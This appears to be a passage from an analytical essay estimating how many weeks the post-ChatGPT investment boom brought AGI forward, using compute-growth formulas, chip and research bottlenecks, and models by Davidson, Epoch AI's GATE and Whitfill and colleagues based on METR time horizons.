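ChatGPT may not have added any particular percentage to spending, but instead moved the whole spending path forward. If spending grows at a logarithmic rate g, moving it forward by a time τ raises it on every date by a factor of e^(g × τ). The acceleration is then

τ × g ÷ G

or the time brought forward multiplied by spending's share of all growth in effective compute. Better chips and algorithms supply the rest, and here they keep their original dates.

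The result depends on which spending moved forward. Hyperscalers' capex has been growing by 70% a year, so g is 0.53, and moving that spending forward by 15 weeks brings AI forward by about three weeks. The cost of the largest training runs has probably been growing three- to fourfold a year. If that spending also moved forward by 15 weeks, AI would arrive six to eight weeks earlier, which reaches the bottom of Habryka's range.

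A later slowdown makes less difference here, because spending and effective compute would probably slow together. In Davidson's slower phase, spending on chips grows at about 22% a year and effective compute at about 92%, both in logarithmic terms. The same 15 weeks of spending growth would then bring effective compute forward by about three and a half weeks.

The lead grows if investment keeps rising faster than its earlier trend. Capex in 2026 will be about 2.6 times what the trend before ChatGPT implied. If training runs were larger by the same factor, which the data up to May 2024 don't suggest, the boom would so far have put the field about 18 weeks ahead. Each further doubling of that ratio before AGI would add 13 weeks. These estimates are for the whole boom, not just ChatGPT's share of it.

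### Chips, power and people

The formula assumes that twice the money buys twice the compute, which isn't true in the short run because a new chip factory takes 1.6–2.2 years to go from construction to production. A rush of orders mostly raises prices or moves chips from one buyer to another. Limited power supplies can also delay a data centre.

*GATE* represents this with a cost that rises faster than the amount of new capacity. If x is the capacity that companies add in a year as a fraction of what already exists, the cost is proportional to

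((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ χ

The constant a sets how soon the bottlenecks start to matter, and χ, which Epoch AI puts above 2, sets how steeply costs then rise. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 3 for χ, doubling a budget that would have expanded capacity by 50% expands it by 79% instead, which is 58% more new capacity for twice the money.

This penalty fades if the extra spending lasts. It depends on how fast companies build relative to what they already own, so after a few years the larger budget supports a larger stock at the usual price. Bottlenecks therefore remove most of the benefit of a spending rush shortly before AGI, but less of the benefit of one that started in 2023 if AGI is still years away.

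Extra researchers run into diminishing returns too. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which 10% more staff, with everything else unchanged, would eventually make algorithms about 6% better. At a G of 2.7, that would bring dates forward by just over a week. This assumes that new staff are as good as existing staff. If half of a payroll increase goes to higher salaries for existing researchers, the effect is halved.

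### Algorithms that depend on compute

So far, algorithms have improved at their own pace however much compute companies buy. That is probably wrong, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and colleagues take the opposite extreme in their main model:

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their estimate of the ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95, though that figure is for staff and compute together. If both rise by the same proportion, a lasting rise of 1 + d in spending raises effective compute by (1 + d)^1.95, once directly and almost once more through better algorithms. The acceleration nearly doubles:

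acceleration = 1.95 × ln(1 + d) ÷ G

A 2–5% rise in investment then makes the date 0.7–1.8 weeks earlier, and a doubling makes it about 26 weeks earlier. If only compute rises and the number of researchers stays the same, the exponent is about 1.3, so a 2–5% rise makes the date 0.5–1.2 weeks earlier and a doubling makes it 18 weeks earlier.

This is enough to bring the formula close to Christiano's one to two weeks without any slowdown. It takes longer to work than the simple version, because researchers have to run the experiments and then train new models with what they learn.

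### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over much of the research, effective compute will grow faster near the end. How this changes the value of an early investment depends on what sets off the speed-up.

Suppose a doubling of spending has put the field 13 weeks ahead, and AI later makes progress 2.5 times as fast. If the speed-up comes on a fixed date, perhaps one set by a law or the opening of a new factory, the lead shrinks to about five weeks, because having twice as much compute is worth less time when compute doubles more quickly. But if the speed-up comes when AI reaches a certain level of ability, the better-funded field reaches that level 13 weeks sooner and keeps its full lead.

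The second case seems more realistic, since AI has to be good at research before it can speed research up. In that case, later slowdowns and accelerations matter less than they seemed to above, as long as they too depend on how capable AI is, not on the date.

### Davidson's investment "wake-up"

Davidson built a fuller model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the dollars spent, the number of operations a dollar buys, and the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation.

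In the model, investment grows at roughly its old rate until the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential, which happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. After that, the human labour going into algorithms grows at 25% a year instead of 20%, and labour and equipment for chip research grow at 17% instead of 4%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also grows rapidly until it reaches a limit.

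ChatGPT could not have caused this wake-up under the model's rule. Like Karnofsky's capability model, the rule ties investment to what AI can do, and Davidson judged from the size of the AI market that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks when he wrote. Yet by 2026 companies were spending as though something like a wake-up had happened. Either AI improved faster than Davidson expected, or investors didn't wait until it could automate 6% of tasks. He acknowledged that he hadn't modelled in detail how revenue or impressive demonstrations would attract money.

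His growth rates still allow a rough estimate of how much an early wake-up matters. In the model, 1% more cumulative research spending makes algorithms about 1.25% better, so raising the growth of that spending from 20% to 25% adds about 6 percentage points to yearly progress. If the wake-up comes 15 weeks early, the gain from algorithms equals at most about a week of progress at his slower rate. Larger training runs also get a head start, and most of it remains if AGI comes before they reach the limit on their share of the world's chips, but it has disappeared if AGI comes later.

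Research on chips has a much larger but slower effect. Each doubling of cumulative spending on it yields about five doublings in operations per dollar. But cumulative spending since the start of the industry has been growing at only 5% a year, so an increase in one year's spending adds little to the total. If annual spending on chip research rose by 5% and stayed there, five years later the cumulative total would be about 1% higher and chips about 6% better. That would bring dates forward by one week at a G of 2.7 and three weeks at Davidson's slower rate, in addition to whatever the same companies gain by buying more chips.

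In Davidson's model, his best guess for the time from 20% to full automation is 12 years with rising human investment alone, but five years if AI also does part of the research. His median date for AGI was 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical guide to the same model, gives 2045. Neither source compares the dates with and without an early burst of investment, though anyone could lower the 6% threshold in the online version and see how far the date moves.

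### GATE and the ideal investor

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner chooses how to divide the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. More compute lets AI automate more tasks, which makes the economy grow, and that growth pays for more compute.

The planner foresees all this, so it invests long before AI earns much. Compute investment may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out. With the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, far more than the $500 billion of OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI calls the 20% result unrealistic and advises using the model to understand how these forces interact, not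 to make precise predictions.

By the simplest formula, with a G of 2.7, a 50-fold rise in spending would bring AGI only about 17 months closer. Bottlenecks would reduce this speedup at first, and better algorithms would eventually increase it.

The standard version of *GATE* can't represent ChatGPT's effect on investors, because it assumes a planner who already knows what AI will be worth. An optional part of the model fits better, because its investors are unsure how much compute automation requires, invest less as a result, and revise their beliefs as they see results. ChatGPT was a result that many investors saw at the same time. Someone could run the model with that revision in November 2022 and again with it 15 weeks later, then compare the resulting AI timelines. The difference would measure how much the disagreement about when investors changed their minds matters, although it would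 depend heavily on their earlier beliefs.

### Studies of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues come closest to a published conversion between compute and time, although they ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly. They measure AI by its "time horizon", METR's term for the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 horizons doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training also grew steadily. If compute drives both larger training runs and better algorithms, the two growth rates must be proportional:

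future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of horizons. In a version that allows for researchers' labour, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead. So if the investment boom kept compute growing at its old pace in a year when it would otherwise have grown half as fast, the boom brought progress forward by five or six months. The strongest argument that ChatGPT had a large effect is that compute could not have kept growing at that pace without the extra investment.

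Over several years the delays get much longer. Whitfill and colleagues compared OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, with a continuation of the old trend. Under the projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder achievements are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

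Their results can also be converted into months of progress gained per unit of spending. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so in this model doubling the compute for research and training doubles the horizon. Horizons used to double every seven months, so at that pace doubling compute brings progress forward by seven months. A lasting 2–5% rise in compute brings it forward by 0.9–2.1 weeks, almost exactly Christiano's guess. If horizons now double every four months and compute matters as much as before, these gains shrink by more than 40%.

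Doubling the largest training run without adding experiments brings dates forward by about half as much. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share algorithms. A model with twice the training compute had a horizon about 37% longer, equal to 3.2 months of progress at the old pace. This agrees with the 13 weeks from the simplest formula, but it isn't independent support, because they used the same measurement to estimate how fast algorithms improve.

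The evidence comes from only two families of models, and the gains seemed to level off slightly among the largest. Allowing for that lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The model also makes faster research depend on more chips, which rules out AI researchers improving algorithms at an ever-increasing pace on the chips they have. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, took a middle position, predicting that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss, and that AI would speed up research substantially once horizons reached tens of hours.

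Longer horizons are not the same as AGI either. METR (2026) points out that all the tasks in its collection are self-contained, whereas most human work that takes months involves other people. An AGI could arguably handle tasks of any length, so horizons would have to start growing faster than exponentially before it arrived. Forecasts that include this speedup depend heavily on how sharp it is, and there is little data on that. The same uncertainty applies to any conversion from compute to an AGI date, because a month of progress may lengthen horizons much less now than it would just before AGI.
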